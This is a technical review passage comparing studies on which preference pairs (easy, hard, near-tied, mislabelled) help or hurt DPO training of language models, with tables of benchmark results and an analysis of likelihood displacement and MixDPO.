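Selective DPO needs about 3.5 times as much training as ordinary DPO, even though it discards half the data, because it also trains six scoring models. Ranking the pairs with smaller scoring models, of 3 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, would cut the compute for scoring by more than half. The published code also includes validation losses for four models, so anyone using one of those can skip the scoring.

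### Hard prompts and stronger models

The closest independent test is in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which studied hard prompts rather than pairs with a high validation loss. The model wrote ten answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, a reward model scored them, and prompts with a low average score counted as hard. For training, the model wrote five answers to each prompt, with the best used as the chosen answer and the worst as the rejected one.

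Xiao and colleagues then trained on the hardest quarter of the prompts and, in three separate runs, on random samples of the same size from the rest. Because the sets are the same size, the amount of training can't explain differences in the results. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training prompts | Tulu 3 (8 billion) | Mistral (7 billion) | Llama 3.1 Instruct (8 billion) |
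|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 17.6 | 23.8 |
| Hardest quarter | 24.2 | 26.0 | 34.3 |
| Easier prompts, average of three runs | 29.5 | 28.6 | 34.8 |

Tulu 3 and Mistral learned less from the hard prompts than from the easy ones, while Llama 3.1 Instruct learned almost equally well from both. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable model can close the gap.

However, Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tulu 3 have the same number of parameters and build on the same pretrained Llama 3.1 network, but differ in their later training. The limit in this experiment therefore depends on what a model has already learned, not on its size. This agrees with the broad idea that difficulty is relative to the model, but it suggests that better training could let the same network use harder prompts.

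Training on the hardest quarter alone also improved every model by 6 to 11 points, so the models could learn from these prompts. The hardest prompts were less useful than the easier ones, though, and adding them to the rest of the data slightly lowered the results for Tulu 3 and Mistral.

Dropping more of the hard prompts helped further. On AlpacaEval 2, Tulu 3 scored 38.9% with the easiest 30% of the prompts, compared with 34.4% with all of them and 33.5% with a random 30%. For Mistral, the scores were 31.4%, 29.2% and 27.9%. The random subset, a control that Gao and colleagues lacked, shows that the gain doesn't come from using less data. However, Xiao and colleagues chose the 30% share using the same benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the lead over training on all prompts was smaller, at 1.3 points for Tulu 3 and 1.9 for Mistral.

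Ordering the prompts from easy to hard brought no benefit. Tulu 3 scored 33.8% in that order and 34.4% in random order, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' view that excluding the hardest pairs matters more than the order of training.

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether the hard prompts did badly because their chosen answers were poor. This is plausible, since *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) identifies the quality of the chosen answers as the main influence on DPO's results. They had Tulu 3 write 20 answers to each hard prompt instead of five, to get a better chosen answer, but the win rate did not improve. It also did not improve when they took the chosen answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, and in one such run it fell to 26.1%.

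Xiao and colleagues infer from this that the model's capacity is the fundamental limit. The test with 20 answers is evidence against poor chosen answers being the cause. The test with the larger model is harder to interpret, because the trained model would rarely have written those answers itself, and DPO may handle them differently.

### Hard pairs with reliable labels

In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues assumed access to a perfect reward model, which eliminated wrong labels. They measured difficulty by the reward gap and found that easier pairs consistently worked better than harder ones, both in DPO and in two other training methods. The advantage was greater for smaller models. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often worked as well as training on the full dataset, or better.

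This supports both parts of the argument, that hard pairs are less useful even without labelling errors and that smaller models are more sensitive to difficulty. Pang and colleagues likewise found that easy pairs worked better than hard ones when they trained a Llama 3 model on three sets of 5,000 pairs with different rating gaps. But a pair with a narrow reward gap is not necessarily difficult for the model. Its two answers are almost equally good, so even a perfect model would gain little from telling them apart.

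Statistics alone can explain why the hardest pairs are less useful. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, Lin and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to analyze how far the loss on a limited sample can be from the loss over all possible data. They found that this error is smaller when the reward differences are large and consistent, and they extended the result to DPO. Deng and colleagues add that reversed labels shrink the learned parameters, and that selecting pairs with large reward differences counteracts this. Neither argument involves model size, so these arguments alone cannot explain why smaller models would benefit more from easy pairs.

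### Learning a pair without learning from it

A model can lower its loss on a pair without getting better at judging other pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, measured this directly with an influence score. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{IF}(d)=\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}\cdot\nabla_\theta\,\ell(d)$$

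where $\ell(d)$ is the loss on a training pair $d$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{val}}$ is the average loss on a separate validation set. If the score is positive, a small training step on the pair also lowers the validation loss. If it is negative, the step raises it.

Zhang and colleagues trained two small models, with 0.6 billion and 1 billion parameters, on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. At several points they divided the pairs into thirds by influence and continued training on each third separately. When they trained on the third with the lowest influence, the training loss fell as usual, but the loss on test pairs rose and the average margin on those test pairs dropped below zero. The models could fit the low-influence pairs, but fitting them made the models worse at ranking other pairs. The researchers consider many of the low-influence pairs noisy or ambiguous.

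Pairs with a low implicit margin tended to have a low influence score, so the low-influence pairs probably overlap with those that Gao and colleagues would call hard. Training on the third with the highest influence scores widened the margins of a few test pairs but narrowed those of many others. The middle third gave the steadiest improvement. This differs from Selective DPO, which always keeps the easiest pairs.

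Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. Wrong labels alone would not produce that pattern. But this analysis uses much smaller models than Gao and colleagues used, and it does not compare different sizes within one family.

These results show that a model can fit even the pairs called "beyond capacity". Such pairs are better described as ones that the model fits in a way that doesn't generalize to new pairs. For example, a model that can't add 15-digit numbers may learn to prefer the shorter answer when it is trained on a correct and an incorrect sum. DPO encourages this because it shrinks the weights of pairs the model has learned, while pairs it hasn't learned keep a weight of about one half.

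GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning mentioned earlier, by contrast compares several of the model's own answers to the same problem, and if all of them are equally wrong, the model learns nothing from that problem. Problems that are too hard should then waste computing time without doing harm. *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026) found roughly this for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, which did as well when trained on the easier problems alone as on the full dataset. But *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, which also used GRPO and tested several model sizes, reports the largest gains from the hardest examples.

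## Why do some studies find the hardest pairs the most useful?

Qi and colleagues do the opposite of Selective DPO. They keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit margins, which are the hardest by that measure, and report that training on them usually works as well as training on the full dataset, or better. Deng and colleagues find that pairs with small margins make worse training data than randomly chosen pairs, and that pairs with large margins are usually better. The findings conflict partly because "small" covers both margins near zero and strongly negative margins, which have very different effects.

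### Training on the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues scored the pairs with an aligned Llama 3 model, then trained a different model, Tulu 3 with 8 billion parameters, on the selected tenth. They tested Tulu 3 on AlpacaEval 2 with GPT-4o as the judge. Its length-controlled win rate was 2.6% before preference training.

| Dataset | Hardest tenth | Random tenth | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP (385,000 pairs rated by people) | 17.92 | 16.58 | 17.84 |
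| Skywork (77,000 pairs) | 20.56 | 19.60 | 18.13 |
| UltraFeedback (61,000 pairs) | 18.41 | 17.53 | 18.44 |
| RLHFlow (100,000 pairs) | 19.85 | 18.57 | 18.74 |

On Skywork, the hardest tenth of the pairs beats the full dataset by 2.4 points, but a random tenth also beats it by 1.5. More than half of the gain therefore comes from training on less data rather than from choosing hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, the hardest tenth and the full dataset are practically tied.

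The random tenth is the fairer comparison, and the hardest tenth beats it by 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a single win rate near 19% is about 1.4 points, and the paper reports no repeated runs. No single lead is convincing, but the hardest tenth led in all four comparisons, which is mild evidence of a real benefit. Preference training itself had a much larger effect. Training on a random tenth raised the win rate by at least 14 points, and choosing the hardest pairs added about one more.

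Qi and colleagues also trained reward models, starting from a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and here the choice of pairs mattered more. On Skywork, training on the hardest tenth of the pairs gave 75.9% accuracy on RewardBench, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 78.1% for all the pairs. The longest tenth gave 73.0%, so a tendency to select long answers could explain about a quarter of the hardest tenth's lead over the random tenth.

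The average hides a large loss in one area. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the reward model trained on the hardest tenth of Skywork scored 61.4%, slightly below the random tenth's 63.4% and far below the 83.5% from the full dataset. It gained most on the difficult chat questions, with 77.9% compared with 68.9% for the full dataset. (The paper puts the share of cases in which the hardest tenth beats the full dataset at more than 67.5%. In its table of reward models, this happens in 11 of 20 cases, or 55%.)

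On SHP, a reward model trained on the hardest 5% of pairs reached only 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10%, 71.1% for the hardest 15%, and 70.1% for the full dataset. Too little data probably doesn't explain the low score at 5%, because that is still about 19,000 pairs, more than twice the size of the selected tenth of Skywork. The very hardest pairs seem to be poor training data, and adding somewhat easier ones makes up for it. Training on a random 5% of SHP would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report that experiment.

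### Does a large gradient make a pair useful?

Qi and colleagues give two reasons for preferring small margins. First, pairs with small margins have more weight in the DPO gradient. Second, a pair with a margin near zero is one on which the model is undecided. They measure this by the entropy of the predicted preference $p=\sigma(m)$:

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest when $p$ is one half, at a margin of 0. Among pairs with margins of zero or more, the weight and the entropy are both highest at zero, so both reasons imply that pairs at zero are the most useful. As the margin falls below zero, the weight keeps rising but the entropy drops, so the two reasons imply different rankings of those pairs.

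| Implicit margin | Gradient weight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

The pair at −2 is the most useful when measured by gradient weight. It is no more useful than the easy pair at 2 when measured by entropy, because the model is equally certain about both, though in opposite directions. Qi and colleagues exclude negative margins from their derivation as undesirable because they indicate an inverted preference. But their method selects pairs by signed margin, starting with the most negative. If more than a tenth of the pairs have negative margins, the selected tenth therefore consists entirely of such pairs.

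Another problem with the gradient argument is that the margins come from the aligned Llama 3 model, not from Tulu 3, the model being trained. At the start of training, every pair has the same weight in Tulu 3's gradient, including the pairs that Llama 3 ranks wrongly. The selected pairs may keep higher weights later, but only if Tulu 3 also learns them slowly.

Even a pair with a truly large gradient may push the model in a bad direction. The influence score that Zhang and colleagues use separates the two. For DPO, leaving out constants, it becomes

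$$\text{IF}(d)\;\propto\;\sigma(-m)\,\bigl\langle v,\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\bigr\rangle$$

where $v$ is the average direction that improves the model on the validation pairs. The first factor is the gradient weight, and it favours small margins. The second measures how well the pair's direction agrees with $v$. If the directions were equally good for all pairs, influence would rise as the margin fell. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite, a correlation of 0.67 between margin and influence for their 1-billion-parameter model. The pairs with small margins must therefore have had much worse directions, enough to outweigh their larger weights. Since the most influential third of the pairs also led to overfitting, this doesn't show that the largest margins are best, but it does undercut the case for small ones.

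Wrong labels can produce large gradients in bad directions. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) reversed 30% of the labels in a stress test. When pairs with negative margins got extra weight with no upper limit, the gradients grew by orders of magnitude and training became unstable.

The uncertainty argument is better suited to choosing which pairs to send to annotators. Before a pair is labelled, its margin has no right or wrong sign, and a label is most informative where the model is uncertain. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* used small margins to select pairs for annotation. Once a pair has a label, a strongly negative margin means that the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order from the label, not that it is uncertain.

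### The baseline called SDPO

Qi and colleagues compare their selection method with one they call SDPO, for which they cite the Selective DPO paper. SDPO's length-controlled win rates were 16.6% on SHP, 17.5% on Skywork, 16.7% on UltraFeedback and 18.1% on RLHFlow. It did no better than a random tenth of the data on any of the four datasets, which looks like direct evidence against Selective DPO.

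The appendix describes a different method, however. It says that SDPO prefers pairs with a large "policy margin" and low uncertainty in a reward model, and that it aims to keep gradients stable. Gao and colleagues rank pairs by validation loss and use no reward model in the ranking. On the other hand, the appendix also says that SDPO needs repeated model training, which does fit Selective DPO and its six scoring models. So it isn't clear which method produced the scores. (It isn't the staged sDPO of Kim and colleagues either.)

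Even a faithful version would have been tested under unusual conditions, because every method in the comparison kept 10% of the data, while Gao and colleagues kept 50% of UltraFeedback. The easiest 10% of pairs may be too repetitive for a model to learn much from, even if training on the easiest half works well.

### Negative, near-zero and large margins

Deng and colleagues tested negative and near-zero margins separately. They trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs at a time from each of three datasets: UltraFeedback, Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. To compute the implicit margin, they first trained a copy of the model on 2,000 random pairs from the same dataset. They computed the reward gap with a reward model from Skywork, and used GPT-4 to judge the results.

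| Pairs used for training | UltraFeedback | Helpful and harmless | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.0 | 92.0 | 36.8 |
| Random | 82.9 | 84.3 | 46.5 |
| Implicit margin, largest | 89.8 | 92.3 | 30.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 77.1 | 81.3 | 43.0 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 37.0 | 32.0 | 19.8 |
| Reward gap, largest | 91.2 | 82.3 | 66.3 |
| Reward gap, near zero | 73.3 | 76.5 | 42.0 |
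| Reward gap, most negative | 25.8 | 69.8 | 22.0 |
| Both large | 91.7 | 90.3 | 83.3 |

(The UltraFeedback scores come from an older version of AlpacaEval with a weaker opponent, so they are much higher than on AlpacaEval 2.)

Models trained on the pairs with the most negative implicit margins, which Qi and colleagues' rule would select first, scored 27 to 52 points below models trained on random pairs. Models trained on pairs with margins near zero scored only 3 to 6 points below the random baseline, a difference that clearly exceeds the noise only on UltraFeedback. Neither result supports the claim that pairs with small margins are the best training data.

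The training curves help explain why the pairs with the most negative margins do damage. The loss on these pairs fell as fast as on the pairs with the largest margins, so the model fit them easily and learned to prefer what the rest of the dataset rejects. The loss stayed high on pairs with margins near zero. If difficulty is measured by how quickly a model fits a pair, the pairs near zero are the hard ones and the negative pairs are easy.

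Training on pairs with large implicit margins did not always help. On TL;DR, it gave a win rate of 30.8%, well below random pairs and even below pairs with margins near zero. On the helpful and harmless dataset, pairs with the largest reward gaps did slightly worse than random pairs.

Deng and colleagues therefore combine both measures. They turn each one into a probability $p_i$ that the label is right, by setting a lower and an upper limit and placing the pair on a straight line between them. The combined probability for two measures is

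$$P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

A pair gets 0.99 if both measures give 0.9, but only 0.5 if one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1, so a low score on either measure keeps a pair out of the selection. This method, called BeeS, came first or close to first on all three datasets.

They repeated the comparison on AlpacaEval 2 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had not yet had preference training. With 6,000 UltraFeedback pairs, a tenth of the data, BeeS reached a length-controlled win rate of 19.5%, compared with 12.3% for random pairs and 17.3% for the full dataset. Selecting pairs only by largest implicit margin gave 19.3%, and only by largest reward gap gave 16.6%. BeeS's advantage over random selection was about 7 points, far larger than the one point Qi and colleagues found for small margins on the same dataset.

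Training only on clear pairs can also degrade a model's output. When Deng and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 and made two passes over 6,000 such pairs, the models sometimes produced repetitive or garbled text, and their win rates fell by more than 10 points. In a Mistral model, the average log-probability of the chosen answers dropped from −400 to −1,400. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass prevented this.

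### A wide reward gap with a small margin

Near-ties and clear pairs that the model hasn't learned can both have small margins, but the reward gap can separate them. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, look for pairs with a wide reward gap and a small margin. (They are a different group from the Huang and colleagues who built the batch scheduler.)

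These studies start from DPO's optimum, where the implicit margin of every pair would equal the true difference in reward. The amount left to learn from a pair is therefore its reward gap minus its current margin. For a pair with a gap of 5 and a margin of 1, that amount is 4, compared with 1 for a pair with a gap of 5 and a margin of 4, or a pair with a gap of 1 and a margin of 0.

With signed margins, this difference is largest when the reward model and the language model rank the two answers in opposite orders by wide margins, and the reward model's ranking may be the wrong one. In one example, the prompt contains a text and a question about what Zulu soldiers are called, with the instruction to reply "No answer" if the text doesn't include the name. The name isn't in the text, but the reward model scored an answer that gave one 6.2 points higher than the correct answer. The language model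 favoured the correct answer by 5.5. The signed difference is 11.7, almost seven times the average for the dataset, so this mislabelled pair would be among the first the rule picks.

Huang, Wu and colleagues therefore use absolute values:

$$a=|\Delta r|-|m|$$

The mislabelled pair now scores only 0.7, below the average of 1.3. To test this more generally, they selected the top tenth of the pairs with each version and asked GPT-4 to judge 1,000 pairs from each selection. GPT-4 agreed with the labels notably more often when the selection used absolute values. This is direct evidence that ranking by signed margins can select mislabelled pairs, although their signed rule includes the reward gap and Qi and colleagues' rule doesn't.

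Using absolute values also excludes correctly labelled pairs that the model ranks wrongly by a wide margin. Leaving them out may do little harm, even though they might seem the most useful to learn from, because Chen and colleagues found that DPO seldom reverses a wrong ranking.

In the experiments, $m$ is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token under the model before training. Huang, Wu and colleagues take this measure from SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, because the usual implicit margin is zero for every pair before training. They rescale $m$ and the reward gap to comparable units and choose the weight of $m$ from five values.

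The models wrote their own answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and ArmoRM labelled them. For a Llama 3 model, training on the best 40% of pairs beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 points in length-controlled win rate and 4.7 points on Arena-Hard. For a Gemma 2 model, the gains were 6.2 and 7.1 points. Selecting pairs only for wide reward gaps or only for small margins also beat random selection, but by less. These runs used the SimPO loss, and a run with DPO on the Gemma model gave the same ranking of methods.

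The combined measure's advantage over the reward gap alone was less consistent in a second experiment, in which the models also wrote new prompts. After DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs plus 10,000 selected new ones, Llama 3 reached 42.8% with the combined measure and 40.0% with the reward gap alone, while Gemma 2 reached 63.9% and 63.3%. Adding 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback pairs instead gave 42.7% for Llama 3 and 62.6% for Gemma 2, so with DPO the pairs selected by the combined measure were hardly better than more of the usual data.

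Huang, Wu and colleagues also prove that picking the pair with the largest remaining distance speeds up training. In their simplified model, a step on a random pair removes on average $1/n$ of the squared error, where $n$ is the number of possible answers, while a step on the picked pair removes at least $2/n$. With ten answers, reducing the squared error to 1% takes about 44 steps with random pairs but at most 21 with picked ones. The proof assumes that the true rewards are known and that the pair is picked again after every step. It also gives every answer its own parameter, so nothing learned from one prompt carries over to another. The proof therefore doesn't address the main worry about hard pairs, which is that a model fits them without learning anything it can use elsewhere.

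By contrast, *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) includes a theorem that DPO converges faster on pairs in which one response has both a much higher reward and a much higher probability under the current model than the other. Theory alone is not enough to decide which pairs to keep, because the answer depends on the assumptions.

### Does the reward gap reconcile the findings?

The reward gap explains some of the conflict. Pairs with margins near zero include both near-ties and clear pairs that the model hasn't learned, which may be why Deng and colleagues got poor results with them. Also requiring a wide reward gap keeps mainly the clear pairs, and Huang, Wu and colleagues got good results with that selection.

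Among pairs with wide reward gaps, Deng and colleagues still get better results by choosing large margins, while Huang, Wu and colleagues get better results by choosing small ones. These findings seem contradictory, probably because the two margins measure different things. A small SimPO margin means that, before preference training, the model rates both answers about equally likely per token. A large DPO margin means that a model trained on other pairs from the dataset has learned to tell the two answers apart. The same pair can have both, in which case the model doesn't yet distinguish the answers but can learn to.

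Zhang and colleagues have a measure that comes close to this idea. It is a pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a model trained on validation data. The difference is large if the pair is still unlearned but becomes easy after training on other pairs. At the start of DPO, the current loss is the same for every pair, so the measure ranks pairs by their loss under the validation-trained model, lowest first, much as Selective DPO does. The complete method combines this difference with the implicit margin, keeps 50% to 64% of the data and improves the win rate over full-data training by an average of 13.58%. Its scores take minutes to compute, while exact influence scores for 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a 1-billion-parameter model.

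The reward gap doesn't explain why the hardest tenth of pairs worked for Qi and colleagues, because they selected pairs without using the gap. The table compares the studies and includes, where reported, length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback prompts.

| Study | Pairs kept | Scoring model | Trained model | Share kept | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
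| Qi and colleagues | Smallest signed implicit margin | Aligned Llama 3 | Tulu 3, 8 billion | 10% | All 18.4, random 17.5 | 18.4 |
| Huang, Wu and colleagues | Wide reward gap, small SimPO margin | ArmoRM and the model before training | Llama 3, 8 billion; Gemma 2, 9 billion | 40% | Random 40% | 2.5 and 6.2 points higher |
| Deng and colleagues | Wide reward gap, large implicit margin | Skywork reward model and a DPO-trained Llama 3.2 | Llama 3, 8 billion | 10% | All 17.3, random 12.3 | 19.5 |
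| Zhang and colleagues | Loss difference combined with implicit margin | The current model and one trained on validation data | Several families | 50–64% | All | 13.58% higher win rate, averaged over several tests |
| Gao and colleagues | Lowest validation loss | Six models trained on halves of the data | Llama 3, 8 billion | 50% | All 18.2 | 24.9 |

*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) also supports selecting clear pairs. It measures how much ratings on separate aspects of the answers conflict and keeps the pairs with the most negative values, presumably those with the least conflict. Training on these pairs worked significantly better than training on the full dataset.

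### Which differences have been tested?

The sign of the margin is the best-tested difference between the studies. The training runs of Deng and colleagues and the GPT-4 check by Huang, Wu and colleagues both indicate that pairs with strongly negative margins are probably poor training data. This makes Qi and colleagues' result harder to explain, because their selection should contain many such pairs.

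The studies may disagree because their scoring models were trained on different data. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on a sample of the dataset being scored, so a negative margin means that a pair contradicts the rest of that dataset. Training on those pairs alone teaches a model the reverse of the dataset's overall preferences. The scoring model that Qi and colleagues used had already gone through its own preference training. For that model, a negative margin may only mean that the new dataset reflects different preferences, such as for another style, and such pairs could still be useful for training Tulu 3. Qi and colleagues also tried scoring models from other families, but all were published aligned models. Scoring one dataset with both kinds of model and training on each selection would test this explanation.

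The share of pairs kept could also matter. In their first experiments, Deng and colleagues used 2,000 pairs, only about 2% to 3% of each dataset, which is a more extreme selection than a tenth. The hardest 5% of SHP scored poorly, which fits this explanation, but that test involved reward models, not DPO.

Stronger models also seem to get more out of hard pairs. Deng and colleagues tested pairs whose two answers are about equally predictable from the prompt, which is another way to define hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, these beat random pairs by 1.6 points for the basic Llama 3 model but by 5.5 points for its Instruct version, which has had much more training. With Qwen2.5, the clearest tenth of pairs beat the full dataset by 6.5 points at 7 billion parameters but by only 0.2 at 14 billion, so the larger model lost almost nothing by training on the unclear pairs as well. This agrees with the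 claim of Gao and colleagues that larger models can handle harder data, but each of these figures comes from a single run.

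## Can hard pairs be kept by training on them differently?

Most of the methods so far move hard pairs, drop them or seek them out, but use the same loss for every pair they keep. In MixDPO, Pang and colleagues instead use DPO on the easier pairs and then train the model to imitate the chosen answers of the hardest ones. They argue that DPO does harm on hard pairs because of likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less probable along with the rejected one.

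### How a chosen answer becomes less probable

Suppose a model can give only three answers to a prompt, and the preference pair marks "No" as chosen and "Never" as rejected. The table uses invented numbers to show two possible outcomes of DPO with $\beta=0.1$.

| | No (chosen) | Never (rejected) | Yes | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.693 |
| Intended outcome | 0.750 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.608 |
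| Likelihood displacement | 0.286 | 0.029 | 0.686 | 0.608 |

In both outcomes "No" is ten times as probable as "Never", so the loss is the same, even though the displaced model mostly answers "Yes". *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep reducing the loss by lowering only the rejected answer's probability.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced this effect in real models by training on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When the small model OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When Llama 3 learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell even more, from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes", so the fall did no harm.

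Their explanation starts from how a model scores words. It turns the prompt into a vector $h$ and scores each word by the inner product of $h$ with the word's own vector. For a single pair, DPO moves $h$ along the difference between the chosen word's vector and the rejected one's. Let the vectors in the example be $(2,1)$ for "No", $(2,-1)$ for "Never" and $(-2,3)$ for "Yes". What "No" and "Never" have in common cancels, leaving $(0,2)$. A unit step in that direction raises the score of "No" by 2, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 6. The last row of the table shows the result once "No" is ten times as probable as "Never". (Real training also changes the word vectors, which the example keeps fixed.)

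For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score called CHES. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the sum over the rejected one:

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_w,H_l\rangle-\lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

In experiments on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, training lowered the probability of the chosen answers more when the set had a higher CHES score. In the lowest-scoring set, their probability rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict these changes.

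Displacement did serious harm when Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach models to refuse unsafe requests. The models wrote both answers in each pair, and in over 70% of the pairs both were refusals. Training cut the refusal rate of Llama 3 Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop, but refusals fell again when more than 15% of the pairs were kept. Adding a supervised term to the loss, which rewards the model for making the chosen answer probable, also prevented the drop but raised refusals less than filtering did. Razin and colleagues think displacement may often be harmless in ordinary instruction-following, since DPO usually improves results there.

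### Close ratings and similar answers

MixDPO selects hard pairs by rating gap, while the theory of displacement concerns answers that the model represents similarly. Two examples from Pang and colleagues show the difference. In each example, the two answers have equal ratings. The answers in the first are identical except that one has "into" where the other has "to". In the second, the user asks how the assistant has been, and one answer explains that an AI has no feelings while the other says it is doing well.

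Only the pair with nearly identical sentences clearly fits the account of displacement. If closeness in meaning predicted displacement, easy pairs would be at greater risk than hard ones, because Pang and colleagues found that pairs with wider rating gaps were closer in meaning.

Near-ties can also do harm because a dataset normally records each comparison once, as a definite win, so DPO pushes as hard on a near-tie as on a clear pair. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises an answer's probability if the answer's true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the model currently implies. For a near-tie, both chances are about one half at the start of training, so data that reflected the true chance would hardly move the model.

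### What MixDPO does

Pang and colleagues sort the UltraFeedback pairs from the widest rating gap to the narrowest and use DPO on those with a gap of at least 0.5. They then switch to supervised training for the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset. The supervised loss for a chosen answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})$$

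The rejected answer doesn't appear in this formula, so the loss can only push the chosen answer's probability up and doesn't push the rejected answer's down. The push is similar in size to DPO's. With $\beta=0.01$ and a starting weight of one half, DPO multiplies the gradient of each chosen token's log-probability by 0.005. For a 200-token answer, the supervised loss uses the same multiplier, $1/200=0.005$. The second stage is therefore roughly DPO without the rejected answers.

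Pang and colleagues justify treating hard pairs differently by citing their DPO runs on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels. On the hard pairs, both AlpacaEval 2 win rates were lower, the loss fell more slowly, and the implicit margins stayed smaller. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar result for image generators. Four images form six possible pairs, and training worked best on the pairs with the widest reward gap and worst on those with the narrowest. Using all six fell in between.

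These comparisons show that close pairs are less useful for DPO, but not that displacement is the reason. Pang and colleagues plot the loss, accuracy and margins for their three difficulty levels, but none of these shows whether the chosen answers became less probable.

### Sorting, dropping and imitating

The ablation separates the parts of the method better than most ablations do. Three runs share the same DPO stage on sorted easy pairs. One then continues with DPO on the hard pairs, one stops, and one switches to supervised training. Pang and colleagues report that sorting and the change of loss each helped. Compared with stopping, the supervised stage clearly raised the length-controlled win rate and slightly lowered the raw one. They show these results in a chart without exact values.

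The experiments lack a run that ends with supervised training on the chosen answers of about 7,000 easy or random pairs. If that run did as well as MixDPO, the gain would come from finishing with a short supervised stage rather than from the hard pairs. The learning rate makes this control more important. Pang and colleagues used cosine decay, and if a single schedule had covered both stages, the supervised one would have received less than 1% of the summed learning rate, too little to change the model much. The rate therefore probably restarted, which gave MixDPO a fresh stage of training that the run without hard pairs lacked.

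The main results include a rerun of Selective DPO, the method that drops the half of the pairs with the highest validation loss.

| Run | Llama 3: length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench | Mistral: length-controlled win rate | Win rate | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.73 | 10.19 | 3.9 | 4.82 | 2.39 | 1.24 | 3.0 | 4.53 |
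| Ordinary DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 | 20.4 | 5.94 | 5.14 | 4.72 | 10.0 | 5.14 |
| Selective DPO | 8.85 | 30.43 | 20.5 | 5.82 | 3.91 | 5.47 | 10.2 | 4.98 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 | 16.6 | 6.17 | 7.67 | 6.71 | 10.2 | 5.55 |

MixDPO has the highest score on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench for both models. But on Arena-Hard it scores 3.8 points below ordinary DPO for Llama 3 and only 0.2 above it for Mistral, so the paper's claim of consistent gains on all three tests is too strong.

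MixDPO may preserve other skills better than DPO or Selective DPO. Mistral scored 38.5% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, both before preference training and after MixDPO, compared with 30.5% after DPO and 28.5% after Selective DPO. All the reported GSM8K scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of 200 questions. If so, MixDPO's eight-point lead over DPO is only about 1.7 standard errors.

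### A benefit confined to tied pairs

The gain on Llama 3 disappears if supervised training covers more of the data.

| Pairs used for supervised training | Length-controlled win rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 9.37 | 16.77 |
| Gap below 0.5 | 14.42 | 36.65 |
| Gap below 1 | 6.48 | 25.47 |
| Gap below 1.5 | 3.80 | 2.61 |
| All pairs, without DPO | 0.27 | 1.74 |

With a threshold of 1.5, about half the pairs get supervised training, and the length-controlled win rate is about the same as before preference training. Imitating all the chosen answers makes the model worse than it was at the start. Pang and colleagues explain that UltraFeedback's chosen answers are better than the rejected ones but not necessarily good enough to imitate. They also compared the thresholds on AlpacaEval 2 itself, and this favours MixDPO in the main results.

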